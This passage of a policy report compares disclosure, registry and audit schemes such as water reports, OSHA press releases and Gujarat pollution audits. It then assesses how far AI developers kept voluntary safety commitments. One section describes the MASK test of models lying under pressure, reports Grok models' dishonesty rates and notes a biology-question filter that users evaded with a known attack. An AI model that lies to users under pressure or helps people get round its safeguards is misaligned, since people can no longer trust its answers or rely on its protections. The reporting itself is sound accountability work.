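- One with 501 to 9,999 has to publish it, for example in a local newspaper.
- One with 10,000 or more has to mail it to customers.
- One with 100,000 or more has to put it online as well.

In *The impacts of the "right to know"* (2008), Bennear and Olmstead used these thresholds to study 517 suppliers in Massachusetts between 1990 and 2003. Larger suppliers, which had to mail their reports, cut their total violations by 30 to 44 per cent. Severe health violations fell by 40 to 57 per cent, according to the Transparency Policy Project.

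Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, extended the work to 46,900 suppliers across the country, using data from 1990 to 2001. They matched suppliers that had to publish with similar ones that did not, and compared how each group's record changed after the rule took effect. Having to publish reduced health violations by about 33 per cent, roughly from one violation every eight years to one every twelve. The improvement was immediate and lasted until the data ended. When they repeated the analysis with a false, earlier start date for the rule, they found no effect, which suggests that the two groups' violation rates had not already been diverging.

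Requiring suppliers to mail reports to customers had no clear additional effect, even though a mailed report should attract more attention than a newspaper notice. One analysis showed a small benefit from mailing and none from posting online, while another showed the reverse. Massachusetts had too few suppliers for the earlier study to separate the effects of each form of disclosure, so the effect it attributed to mailing may have come from publication of any kind.

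It is also unclear why publication worked. Water customers can hardly punish their supplier, because nearly every supplier is a local monopoly. Switching to bottled water would barely reduce a supplier's sales, since Baker and colleagues estimate that people drink only about 3 per cent of the water they use at home. Voters might have complained to local politicians, but then we might expect suppliers' responses to vary with their customers' income, education or politics, and the researchers found no consistent sign of this.

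Baker and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that writing the reports led suppliers to improve how they worked, although the researchers had no data on this. The suppliers had been reporting violations to the federal government for years, so they probably already knew about the problems in the reports. Managers may have paid more attention to a problem once they had to describe it to their neighbours.

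Some of the reported improvement may not be real. Government auditors estimated that states correctly passed on 76 per cent of health violations to the federal database. Earlier research in Massachusetts had found suppliers sampling their water in ways that avoided a violation. Baker and colleagues did not check for this nationally, which would have meant going through paper files for more than 46,000 suppliers. They did check whether suppliers were killing more microbes by adding more disinfectant, which leaves by-products that may cause cancer. Violations of the by-product limits did not rise, but they were rare to begin with, and several by-products had no limit at the time.

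The effect disappeared in one test that excluded suppliers serving more than 10,000 people, so publication may have had little effect on small suppliers.

The health standards were legally binding both before and after the reports began, so the threat of enforcement can't explain why suppliers that had to publish them improved more than the others. But the reports might have achieved less if no regulator had been able to enforce the standards.

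### Learning from a neighbour's bad press

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces American workplace safety rules, can inspect very few of the workplaces it regulates. It and its state counterparts carried out 75,000 inspections in 2016, covering less than 1 per cent of 8 million workplaces. OSHA has tried to increase the effect of each inspection by publicising the worst results. In April 2009, for example, it fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275 and issued a press release about it. The local newspaper ran the story the same day and mentioned the plant's missing guardrails.

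Some OSHA regional offices already had a rule for when to issue a press release about an inspection, and in May 2009 headquarters gave every region one. An office would issue a release whenever the fines from an inspection reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff as a natural experiment. Where the cutoff was $40,000, a workplace with $41,000 in fines was much like one with $39,000, but only the first would appear in a press release. OSHA did not publicize the cutoff, so employers had little chance to keep their fines just below it.

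Johnson focused on neighbouring workplaces. After a press release, other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres had 73 per cent fewer violations, although the press release did not mention them. They also had fewer injuries. By comparison, earlier research had found that an inspection reduced later violations at the inspected workplace by 28 to 48 per cent. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match one press release. Johnson's 2017 draft had put the number at 40 or more, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but both estimates are large. OSHA records violations only where it inspects, so the comparison could mislead if a press release changed which workplaces OSHA inspected, a problem Johnson's appendix discusses.

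Workplaces just above and just below the cutoff paid almost the same fines, so the comparison isolates the effect of publicity. But the publicity was about heavy fines imposed by a government agency. Nearby employers may have cleaned up because it reminded them that OSHA could fine them too. Johnson cites a study of environmental enforcement by Shimshack and Ward that supports this reading. It found that inspections reduced violations across the state when they ended in a fine, but otherwise had no detectable effect on other firms.

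Evidence on trade unions points the other way. Johnson compared areas with strong and weak unions, judging strength by local union membership and state laws that limit union power. Press releases led to large improvements where unions were strong and none where they were weak. If employers had feared only OSHA, they should have reacted in both kinds of area. Johnson argues that organised workers can use bad publicity to demand safer conditions or higher pay. Publicity deterred employers only where its audience had some power over them, as the inequality for Alder would predict, although places with strong unions may differ from others in ways he did not measure.

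The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) points out that unions have declined and local newspapers are struggling. OSHA's press releases could therefore lose their effect even if the agency kept issuing them.

### Why auditors lied in Gujarat

Press releases and registries are useful only if their information is reliable. OSHA publicised violations that its own inspectors had found, but many monitoring schemes rely on private auditors, whom the audited company usually chooses and pays.

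The Indian state of Gujarat set up such a scheme in 1996, after ordinary government inspections had failed to control industrial pollution. Factories with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor to visit three times a year, measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Auditors needed a licence, which they could lose for a false report, and could not work for the same factory for more than three years in a row.

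In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) checked pollution auditors' readings by sending independent engineers to measure the same pollutants soon afterwards. For particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, auditors reported 93 per cent of factories as within the legal limit, but the engineers found 59 per cent above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously clean. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as compliant.

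Auditors had good financial reasons to file false reports. A factory could shop around for a lenient auditor, so an honest one risked losing customers. Factories also reported paying only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the study, cost around 40,000 to carry out. An auditor could still make a profit by inventing the measurements. The regulator knew the reports were unreliable and barely looked at them, so false ones were less likely to be caught.

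With the regulator's help, the researchers ran a two-year experiment with all 473 eligible factories around two large cities. About half kept the old system. The other half came under a new one:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning.
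4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules than at the others. The same firms were more truthful under the new incentives, so the old system had not simply attracted dishonest firms.

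The reforms were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Higher pay alone would probably have done little, as an auditor could have taken the money and kept inventing numbers. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But the gap between the highest and lowest payment was 17,500 rupees, while Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking and analysing real samples added about 26,000 to an auditor's costs. By those figures, the bonus did not cover the extra cost of honest work. Auditors probably also worried that they would lose future work or their licence because of the repeat measurements.

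### What truthful audits did to pollution

Better audits also reduced pollution. Six months after the final audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300.

Compliance hardly improved, however. The share of readings within the legal limits was 57 per cent under the old system and less than three points higher under the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Almost all the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest factories, which polluted less but did not necessarily get within the limits.

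The way the regulator punished factories explains this pattern. When it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70 per cent of its actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off the factory's power. For factories less than 50 per cent above the limit, that share was under 10 per cent. Accurate audits therefore deterred the factories that had most to fear from the regulator and made little difference to the rest. The threat was real, since about one factory in ten had lost its power or water at least once in the year before the study.

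The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that auditors report more honestly when the audited company does not choose or pay them. It gives only weak evidence on whether audits can change conduct without penalties, and that evidence is if anything discouraging, because factories that faced only mild consequences for a bad report did not noticeably clean up.

### Who should pay the auditor

In every audit market Duflo and colleagues could name, the audited party hires its own auditor, which they argue creates a conflict of interest. Credit rating agencies, for instance, usually earn their fees from the companies whose debt they rate. Research on one agency found that its internal monitoring team judged complex debt products more accurately than the team that dealt with clients.

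Some psychologists have argued that auditors cannot stay impartial once they work closely with a client, even if they mean to be honest. The Gujarat results are more hopeful, since the same firms behaved quite differently when someone other than the client assigned and paid them. A more common remedy is to limit how long an auditor may serve a client, but Gujarat's auditors lied despite such a limit. A new auditor that wants the next contract has as much reason to be lenient as the old one.

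Random assignment would be harder where an auditor needs months to understand its client. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for such audits, including those of financial accounts, and audits of AI developers would probably need them too. Longer assignments give the two sides more time to become friendly, which makes repeat checks by someone else more important. The repeat checkers could also be corrupted eventually, and a two-year experiment was too short to show whether this happens.

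### Why the results can't simply be ranked

| Instrument | Comparison | Main result | Penalty in the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry: journal editors' rule | Before and after a deadline in 2005 | Registrations rose steeply | No fine, but journals refused unregistered trials |
| Registry: reminders (Maruani and colleagues) | Randomised | Results posted for 24% of trials, against 14% | Legal fines that the government had not used |
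| Disclosure: water reports in Massachusetts | 517 suppliers of different sizes | Total violations down 30–44% at larger suppliers | Binding health standards |
| Disclosure: water reports nationally (Baker and colleagues) | 46,900 suppliers; larger ones that had to publish, matched with smaller ones by region, ownership, water source and past violations | Health violations down 33% | Binding health standards |
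| Disclosure: safety press releases (Johnson) | Neighbours of workplaces just above and below a cutoff | Violations down 73% within 5 km | Fines of at least $40,000 |
| Audit: Gujarat (Duflo and colleagues) | 473 factories, randomised | False compliance reports down 80%, pollution down 0.21 standard deviations | Closure, loss of power and water |

The results measure different things, so the press releases were not necessarily more effective than the water reports. The instruments also do different jobs, since an audit establishes what happened, a registry makes it easy to look up, and disclosure brings it to people's attention. Gujarat's old audit reports failed to establish what happened, so publishing them would only have spread false information.

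All the duties in the table were easy to define, such as registering a trial before its first patient enrolls or keeping a pollutant below a limit. The auditors who certified members of Responsible Care checked management systems instead, and their audits had no detectable effect on emissions. An AI developer's promise to publish a test report by the day of release would suit a registry, public disclosure or an outside audit, but a promise to "work toward" sharing information would not.

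The journal rule is the most encouraging case for commitments without fines, because researchers complied in order to publish. In AI, the organisations that run well-known benchmarks, for example, could refuse to list a model until its developer had filed a safety report in a public registry. They would have to act together, as the journal editors did, or developers could turn to a less demanding benchmark. The rule would also work only for things a developer must do before the listing, so it would not make anyone report an incident six months later, just as the journals' rule did not make researchers post their results.

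It is less certain whether readers need the power to punish. Employers ignored bad publicity about nearby employers where workers had little power, but water suppliers improved even though their customers could not switch. Perhaps the suppliers had little reason to resist, since they had no competitors and could fix many problems by paying closer attention. A leading AI developer is more like the employers than the water suppliers if keeping a promise means giving up time or money while its rivals continue.

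The Gujarat reforms would be the hardest to copy in a voluntary scheme. Developers could pay into a common fund, let an outside body assign their auditors, and accept random repeat checks. But a factory in Gujarat could not refuse its assigned auditor, whereas a developer that disliked its auditor could leave the scheme, and the auditor would know that when writing its report.

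## How many of their tracked commitments have AI developers kept?

Researchers relying mostly on company websites found that AI companies had kept about half of their White House promises by the end of 2024, and that twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories had published a safety framework by December 2025. This evidence is harder to check than the auditors' reports in Gujarat, which engineers could test by measuring the same chimney again.

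### The White House promises

Wang and colleagues answered their thirty yes-or-no questions for each of the sixteen companies that signed the 2023 commitments. Two team members worked separately, using only what the companies had released by 31 December 2024, and gave the same answer 76 per cent of the time. The whole team then settled the disagreements. The companies' average score was 52 per cent in the conference proceedings version of the paper and 53 per cent in another version.

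The table sorts the scores by when each company signed and whether it belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most capable models.

| Signed | Forum members | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67% | Inflection 37% |
| September 2023 | – | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, Adobe 37%, Palantir 37%, Scale AI 37%, Stability AI 37% |
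| July 2024 | – | Apple 13% |

The companies scored lowest on the promise to protect unreleased model weights, averaging 17 per cent. (One version of the study also gives 22.9 per cent, but 17 fits the company scores it reports.) Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, which means only that the researchers found no public evidence of protection. Meta, one of the eleven, publicly released the weights of its main models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the promise was a poor fit for some signatories because they hardly develop models.

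Some of the high scores are also misleading. Companies averaged 92 per cent on marking AI-generated sound and images, but many made neither and so passed automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84 per cent. All sixteen earned a point for joining a forum to share information because they belonged to the same government consortium, but it wasn't clear that members told one another about risks there. Every company reported what its models could do, which any company would do anyway to sell a model. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, by agreeing to let a federal institute test their models.

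The White House appointed nobody to check compliance, and Wang and colleagues published their scores only after the period they covered. The 52 per cent is therefore roughly what companies did, or at least documented, without formal monitoring. They did face some informal scrutiny. After a year, a journalist at *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories for an account, and six replied. Researchers could ask the same thirty questions again to see whether companies improved once their scores were public.

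### Why the forum's members came out on top

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. They averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged about 40 per cent.

A small part of this gap comes from the scoring. One of the thirty points was for belonging to a body that shares information about risks, and most companies that earned it did so through the forum. That point is worth only about 3 percentage points, and the gap is about 34.

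Membership in the Frontier Model Forum may also have helped companies comply. The forum publishes technical reports meant partly to help its members carry out voluntary commitments. The four companies that founded it in July 2023 all scored higher than Amazon and Meta, which joined in May 2024. This is consistent with membership helping, but the founders may have cared more about safety from the start.

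Forum membership is hard to separate from early signing, because all six members signed in July 2023 and Inflection was the only other company that did. Inflection scored 37 per cent, so signing early was evidently not enough for a high score, though one company is weak evidence.

Size alone can't explain the gap either. Apple is one of the largest companies and came last, far behind the much smaller Anthropic. The six members were all building some of the most capable models. The White House wrote its commitments for such companies, which were likely to have safety teams and test reports already. Wang and colleagues similarly suspect that the first signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better. This fit is probably the main reason for the gap, and the members would have scored high even if neither the pledge nor the forum had changed anything.

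### The Seoul frameworks

The Seoul signatories' promise to publish a safety framework is easier to check because it was due by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. Nine days later, The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for AI companies to keep their word, graded the sixteen original signatories. It found that six had publicly met every part of the promise. Anthropic received the best grade, a B-, and six companies received an F.

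METR checks only whether a company has published a framework. By March 2025, it counted twelve companies that had done so among the signatories, which had grown to twenty. Ten of the twelve were original signatories. The Midas Project was satisfied with only six, so at least four original signatories had published frameworks that it considered incomplete or too late.

The deadline seems to have mattered. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025. METR had already counted twelve by March, so at least seven must have appeared within about three months, around the time of the summit. Medical researchers similarly rushed to register their trials before the journal editors' deadline. California had not yet enacted its law on safety frameworks, but some companies may have been preparing for regulation they expected.

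The count stopped rising after March, and METR still counted twelve in December 2025. METR lists six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) likewise counted eight signatories that had not kept the promise, including all three Chinese ones. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework in June 2026.

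METR's public list therefore had no visible effect on the companies that had missed the deadline. It may have had more effect on the others, if some of them published to avoid appearing on it, but nobody has tested this.

A published framework can also contain very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the nonprofit SaferAI, assessed the twelve documents against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. The standard is demanding for a young industry, but a company that copied the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54 per cent. Cohere kept its promise to publish a framework and is counted among METR's twelve, but its document met hardly any of the criteria.

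### Grades that went up and down

Some graders judge a company's safety practices as a whole, whether or not it made any promises about them. The best known is the Future of Life Institute, which published the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. Its staff gather evidence on 37 indicators in six areas and send companies a survey. Seven outside experts then grade each company in the areas they know about, weighting the indicators as they see fit. The six areas count equally towards the overall grade, which runs from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A).

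| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score in Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 |

Only a few of the indicators behind these grades concern voluntary commitments, so the grades don't measure the share of its promises a company kept. A company that had made no promises could still get a failing grade.

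OpenAI's fall is too small to mean much. The company scored 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and one passage of the index still lists its grade as a C+.

xAI's fall is larger. The institute had added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, to the area called Current Harms, in which xAI received an F. But an overall D requires at least 1.0, so xAI must have lost at least 0.35 points. For Current Harms alone to cause that, xAI's grade there would have had to drop by more than two full letters. The new indicators probably explain only part of the fall. The panel also found "gaping holes" in xAI's tests for dangerous abilities, and for the first time since the index began, xAI did not answer the survey.

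Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework and testing its models more. The company may have wanted a better grade, but the institute notes that several companies expanded their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. xAI also updated its framework, but its grade fell. Because the two companies moved in opposite directions under the same grader, and new laws were arriving at the same time, the grades can't show whether grading changed any company's conduct.

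### When the grader asked for information

The Foundation Model Transparency Index provides better evidence that grading companies can change what they do, at least for a while. University researchers score companies on whether they disclose 100 facts about their main model, such as the source of its training data and the energy used to train it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the index's three editions.

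| Edition | Companies | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

In 2023 the researchers used only what companies had already published. The next year they asked each company to submit a report, and companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 points. Every company the researchers scored in both years disclosed something new. Much of the rise in the average score came from these disclosures, and companies probably would not have published so many of these facts in this form if nobody had asked. The email reminders to medical researchers worked in a similar way. Some of the answers were easy to give, however, including several that merely confirmed that a company had not used human workers to create training data.

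After the earlier improvement, the index's average score fell by 17 points in 2025. The new edition had harder questions and added some secretive companies, such as xAI, but these changes do not fully explain the drop. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37, and a uniformly harder test would not have produced such different results. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but did not do so in 2025. The researchers had to compile the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, which had both supplied reports the year before. A company that stops cooperating with the index faces no penalty beyond a lower score.

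The five forum members in the 2025 edition all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain nothing from a high one. If so, a public ranking might stop the worst secrecy among well-known companies without making any of them very open. But Alibaba and DeepSeek, which are not members, also ranked in the middle, so the pattern may have another cause.

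Meta improved in the Future of Life Institute's index within months of losing nearly half its score on this measure. The two results are compatible because a company can test its models more carefully while revealing less about how it built them.

### Graders with a cause

A developer with a bad grade can object that the grader, the Future of Life Institute, is a campaigner. The institute does have strong views. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes its chair, Max Tegmark, as saying that "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff". The institute's indicators include whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Outside experts decide the grades, but the institute chooses the experts and the indicators.

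Graders may also be too close to the industry. One of the Transparency Index's lead authors took a job at Google in October 2025, though the researchers had finished the scores by then and a colleague reviewed his work.

The Midas Project, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute all rank Anthropic first, and Wang and colleagues rank it second. This agreement is modest reassurance that the graders' opinions aren't driving the results. It is only modest because the graders all read much the same company documents, and the Future of Life Institute used evidence that SaferAI had collected.

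Mistral, which came last in the AI Safety Index, lacks the safety framework it chose to promise at Seoul. That promise stands even if the index's criteria fit Mistral poorly, as the company could argue. A sixth of the grade depends on plans for controlling AI that might match or exceed human abilities, and a company whose leaders play down that danger will naturally have no such plan.

Scores from different years are hard to compare when the criteria change. For this reason, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) advised readers to treat the Transparency Index's fall with caution. But questions also go out of date as companies find new ways to train and use models. Graders could keep a fixed core of questions and report those results separately, so readers could see how much of a change in scores came from the companies rather than the criteria.

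### What public documents leave out

Grading companies on public documents can also give them the wrong incentives. Suppose Alder gives its outside laboratory the promised thirty days but never mentions it, while Birch announces thirty days and gives ten. Alder gets a zero and Birch gets full marks. Once both companies know how the grading works, Alder can raise its score by publishing what it already does, and the grading gives Birch no reason to allow the laboratory more time.

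The Future of Life Institute admits that it has to assume official reports are true and that it can't easily tell a secretive company from a careless one. A company can also be transparent without keeping all its commitments. IBM scored 95 in the Transparency Index, the highest score in the index's history, but METR does not count it among the companies that published the safety framework they promised at Seoul.

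A count of kept promises also doesn't show whether developers have weakened or abandoned others. The Future of Life Institute reported in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause.

No grader has a good comparison group. Graders choose companies because they are prominent or have signed a commitment, so ungraded companies tend to be smaller or less advanced. The AI Safety Index includes two major developers that never signed the Seoul commitments, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Neither has published a safety framework, while five of the seven signatories in the index have. Signing could explain the difference, but both non-signatories are Chinese, work under different laws, and might have ignored the commitments even if they had signed.

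Researchers could get better evidence from two inexpensive studies. They could put Wang and colleagues' thirty questions to developers that never signed the White House commitments, and repeat this every year for both signatories and non-signatories. They could also score twenty mid-sized developers privately, publish the scores of ten chosen at random, and score all twenty again a year later. If the ten with public scores improved more than the other ten, publicity would be the most likely reason. The leading developers are too few and too well known for such a trial, so its results might not apply to them.

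## What did AI developers do when a breach became public?

Individual breaches can show how a company reacts to being caught, which a yearly score can't, because the promise, the breach, the exposure and the reply usually each have a date. If exposure deters developers, one that is caught should correct the breach and be slower to repeat it. Five disputes from 2025 and 2026 allow a rough test. In most of them, the company denied the breach or never answered the charge, so several of these breaches are only alleged.

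### xAI's late framework

On 10 February 2025, the deadline for its Seoul commitment, xAI (2025) published a draft safety framework. The draft covered only future models "not currently in development", and xAI planned to replace it "within three months", or by 10 May. The Midas Project did not accept the draft and listed xAI that month among the companies that had fallen short.

The Midas Project also noticed when xAI missed its May deadline for a new version. *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* (Wiggers, 2025) reported the lapse in TechCrunch on 13 May, and *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025) reported it a day later. xAI did not publicly acknowledge the missed deadline. In July the company released a new flagship model, Grok 4, and Fortune (2025) pointed out that xAI had disclosed no safety testing, although the Seoul signatories had promised to be open about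 their risk assessments.

xAI published the finished framework on 20 August, 102 days after its own deadline, along with a model card for Grok 4. The criticism may have helped, since it had flared up again a month earlier. But California's legislature was debating a law on safety frameworks that summer, and xAI had always said it would finish the document. At most, exposure got the company to do late what it had promised to do on time.

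### xAI's limit on lying

The August framework contained a number that outsiders could check, which is rare among AI commitments. xAI (2025) stated that it would deploy a model only if its dishonesty rate was "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK is a set of 1,000 questions that measures whether a model lies under pressure:

1. The tester puts the model in a situation that rewards lying. In one question the model plays a zoo's marketing assistant, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths.
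2. The tester asks about the same fact in a neutral setting to find out what the model believes.
3. If the model's beliefs are consistent and its answer under pressure contradicts them, the answer counts as a lie.

When xAI announced the limit, its main model, Grok 4, already met it with a dishonesty rate of 43 per cent. Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a rate of 71.9 per cent for a new programming model. xAI had measured this on the final version before release.

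xAI did not mention the limit in its model card. It suggested that its safety training might have raised the rate by teaching the model to answer every request that showed no clear intent to do something prohibited. xAI said the result did not "pose serious concerns" because the model was for coding and few people would use it as a general assistant, but it acknowledged on the same card that customers could use the model as a general-purpose chatbot.

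xAI's framework contained no exception for coding models. It did allow that the expected benefits of a particular type of release might outweigh the risks a benchmark had identified. xAI could have relied on that clause but did not cite it. The clause's example, giving a model with risky hacking skills to trusted defenders, was also quite different from xAI's release. The case that xAI broke its promise is therefore strong.

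Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog AI Lab Watch, found the discrepancy by reading xAI's documents. The Information's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* reported it the same week in September 2025 that California's governor signed Senate Bill 53. xAI had not replied to AI Lab Watch's criticism by the time the watchdog published *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* on its blog. AI Lab Watch also argued that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. If so, even perfect compliance would have done little to make xAI's models safer.

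xAI kept publishing the score. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) supply the later figures in this table.

| Model | Date of card | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% |
| Grok 4.1, reasoning before it answers | November 2025 | 49% |
| Grok 4.1, answering directly | November 2025 | 46% |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27%, on a modified test |

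The later models all met the limit, but this is weak evidence that exposure made xAI more careful, because the main models had met it before the exposure too, and their rate went up at first. The 49 per cent is a very narrow pass, since with 1,000 questions chance alone can move a score by about three points either way. xAI thought the later fall to 27 per cent might have come from the model following instructions better, and the change to the test may also explain some of it.

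A second limit in the August framework was harder to check. xAI promised that its models would answer fewer than 5 per cent of restricted questions about biology and chemistry, but did not say whether the limit applied when users tried to trick the model. With Grok 4.1, xAI's filter missed 3 per cent of restricted biology questions when users asked them plainly, and 20 per cent when they used a known type of attack. Even the 20 per cent miss rate does not prove a breach, because the model may refuse questions that the filter misses.

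In December 2025, xAI (2025) revised the framework to comply with California's new law and kept both limits. The version that took effect on 30 June 2026 dropped them, and xAI (2026) now judges whether a risk is "acceptable" from the evidence as a whole. This is a retreat, although xAI was not avoiding an obvious failure, because its latest published score was far below 50 per cent. xAI may have rewritten the framework to follow the European Union's code of practice, since the new text borrows the code's structure and terms. A fixed number had also become riskier to keep, because a developer can now face a legal penalty for breaking its own framework.

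### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety report that its White House commitments called for. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later Fortune reported that the report still hadn't appeared. Google published a short model card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release.

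The dispute continued after Google published the model card. In August 2025, sixty British legislators signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments with the March release, according to Time. Google maintained that it was keeping them. The letter can't have prompted the card, which had come out four months earlier. Fortune's questions came before the card, but Google was already promising one, so they may only have sped up its publication.

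Users lose out when a safety report is late, because they rely on a model most heavily before anyone outside the company knows how it performed in safety tests. Late reports are also common. For example, OpenAI published its report on Deep Research, a tool that compiles long answers from the web, weeks after releasing the tool.

Google's later conduct is a better test of deterrence than the April card. When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, it published the model card at the same time. The earlier criticism may have prompted this, but by then California law also required large developers to publish a report when they released a new frontier model.

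### Google's Deep Think update

In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer before answering. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.

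In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes how Google responded when The Midas Project asked whether the company had published new risk evaluations. Google first replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When asked again, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and found the model safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along. Gallagher writes for The Midas Project, so this is a critic's account.

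The inference about the new model is plausible but unproven. The alleged breach doesn't depend on it, because a score that more than doubles looks like a material increase in performance whichever model produced it. Google's second reply matters more. In the words Gallagher quotes, Google promised evaluations but did not mention publishing them, so if it ran the additional tests, it may have kept that promise even though outsiders can't confirm it. In response to the questioning, Google provided one more sentence but no test results.

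### OpenAI and the wording of its own framework

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in the same month. It was the first that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity capability under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. According to The Midas Project, that label obliged OpenAI to put safeguards in place against misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions. OpenAI said at the start of its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but conceded on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

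OpenAI defended itself by calling its wording "ambiguous". It said it had meant the safeguards to apply only when a model could also work independently for long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not been shown to do. But it admitted that it had no robust way to measure that ability. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz both concluded that the text was not ambiguous.

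OpenAI's reading is hard to reconcile with a cautious policy, because a safeguard that depends on an ability nobody can measure may never apply. But companies do draft policies badly, and Chayes and Chayes would treat this as a reason to clarify the rule. Gallagher points out that no outside body had the authority to decide what the words meant before OpenAI released the model, so the company's interpretation stood. Gallagher reports no change to the model's safeguards after the complaint.

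By February 2026, California's law on safety frameworks was in force, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so the two disputes that month were not pure tests of commitments without fines. If anything, they suggest that a modest fine adds little deterrence when the company can dispute what it promised.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic changed its safety commitment openly, so nobody had to detect a breach. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed it to pause if a model reached a certain capability before matching safeguards were in place. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, which dropped this core commitment. According to Semafor, if Anthropic lacked a significant lead over a competitor, it no longer promised to pause. Anthropic presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and become more transparent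 and accountable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet.

Anthropic's main reason for its new policy was competition. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, it warned that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research at the leading edge. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also blamed politics, writing in a passage quoted by Firstpost that government policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, while discussion of safety had made little progress at the federal level.

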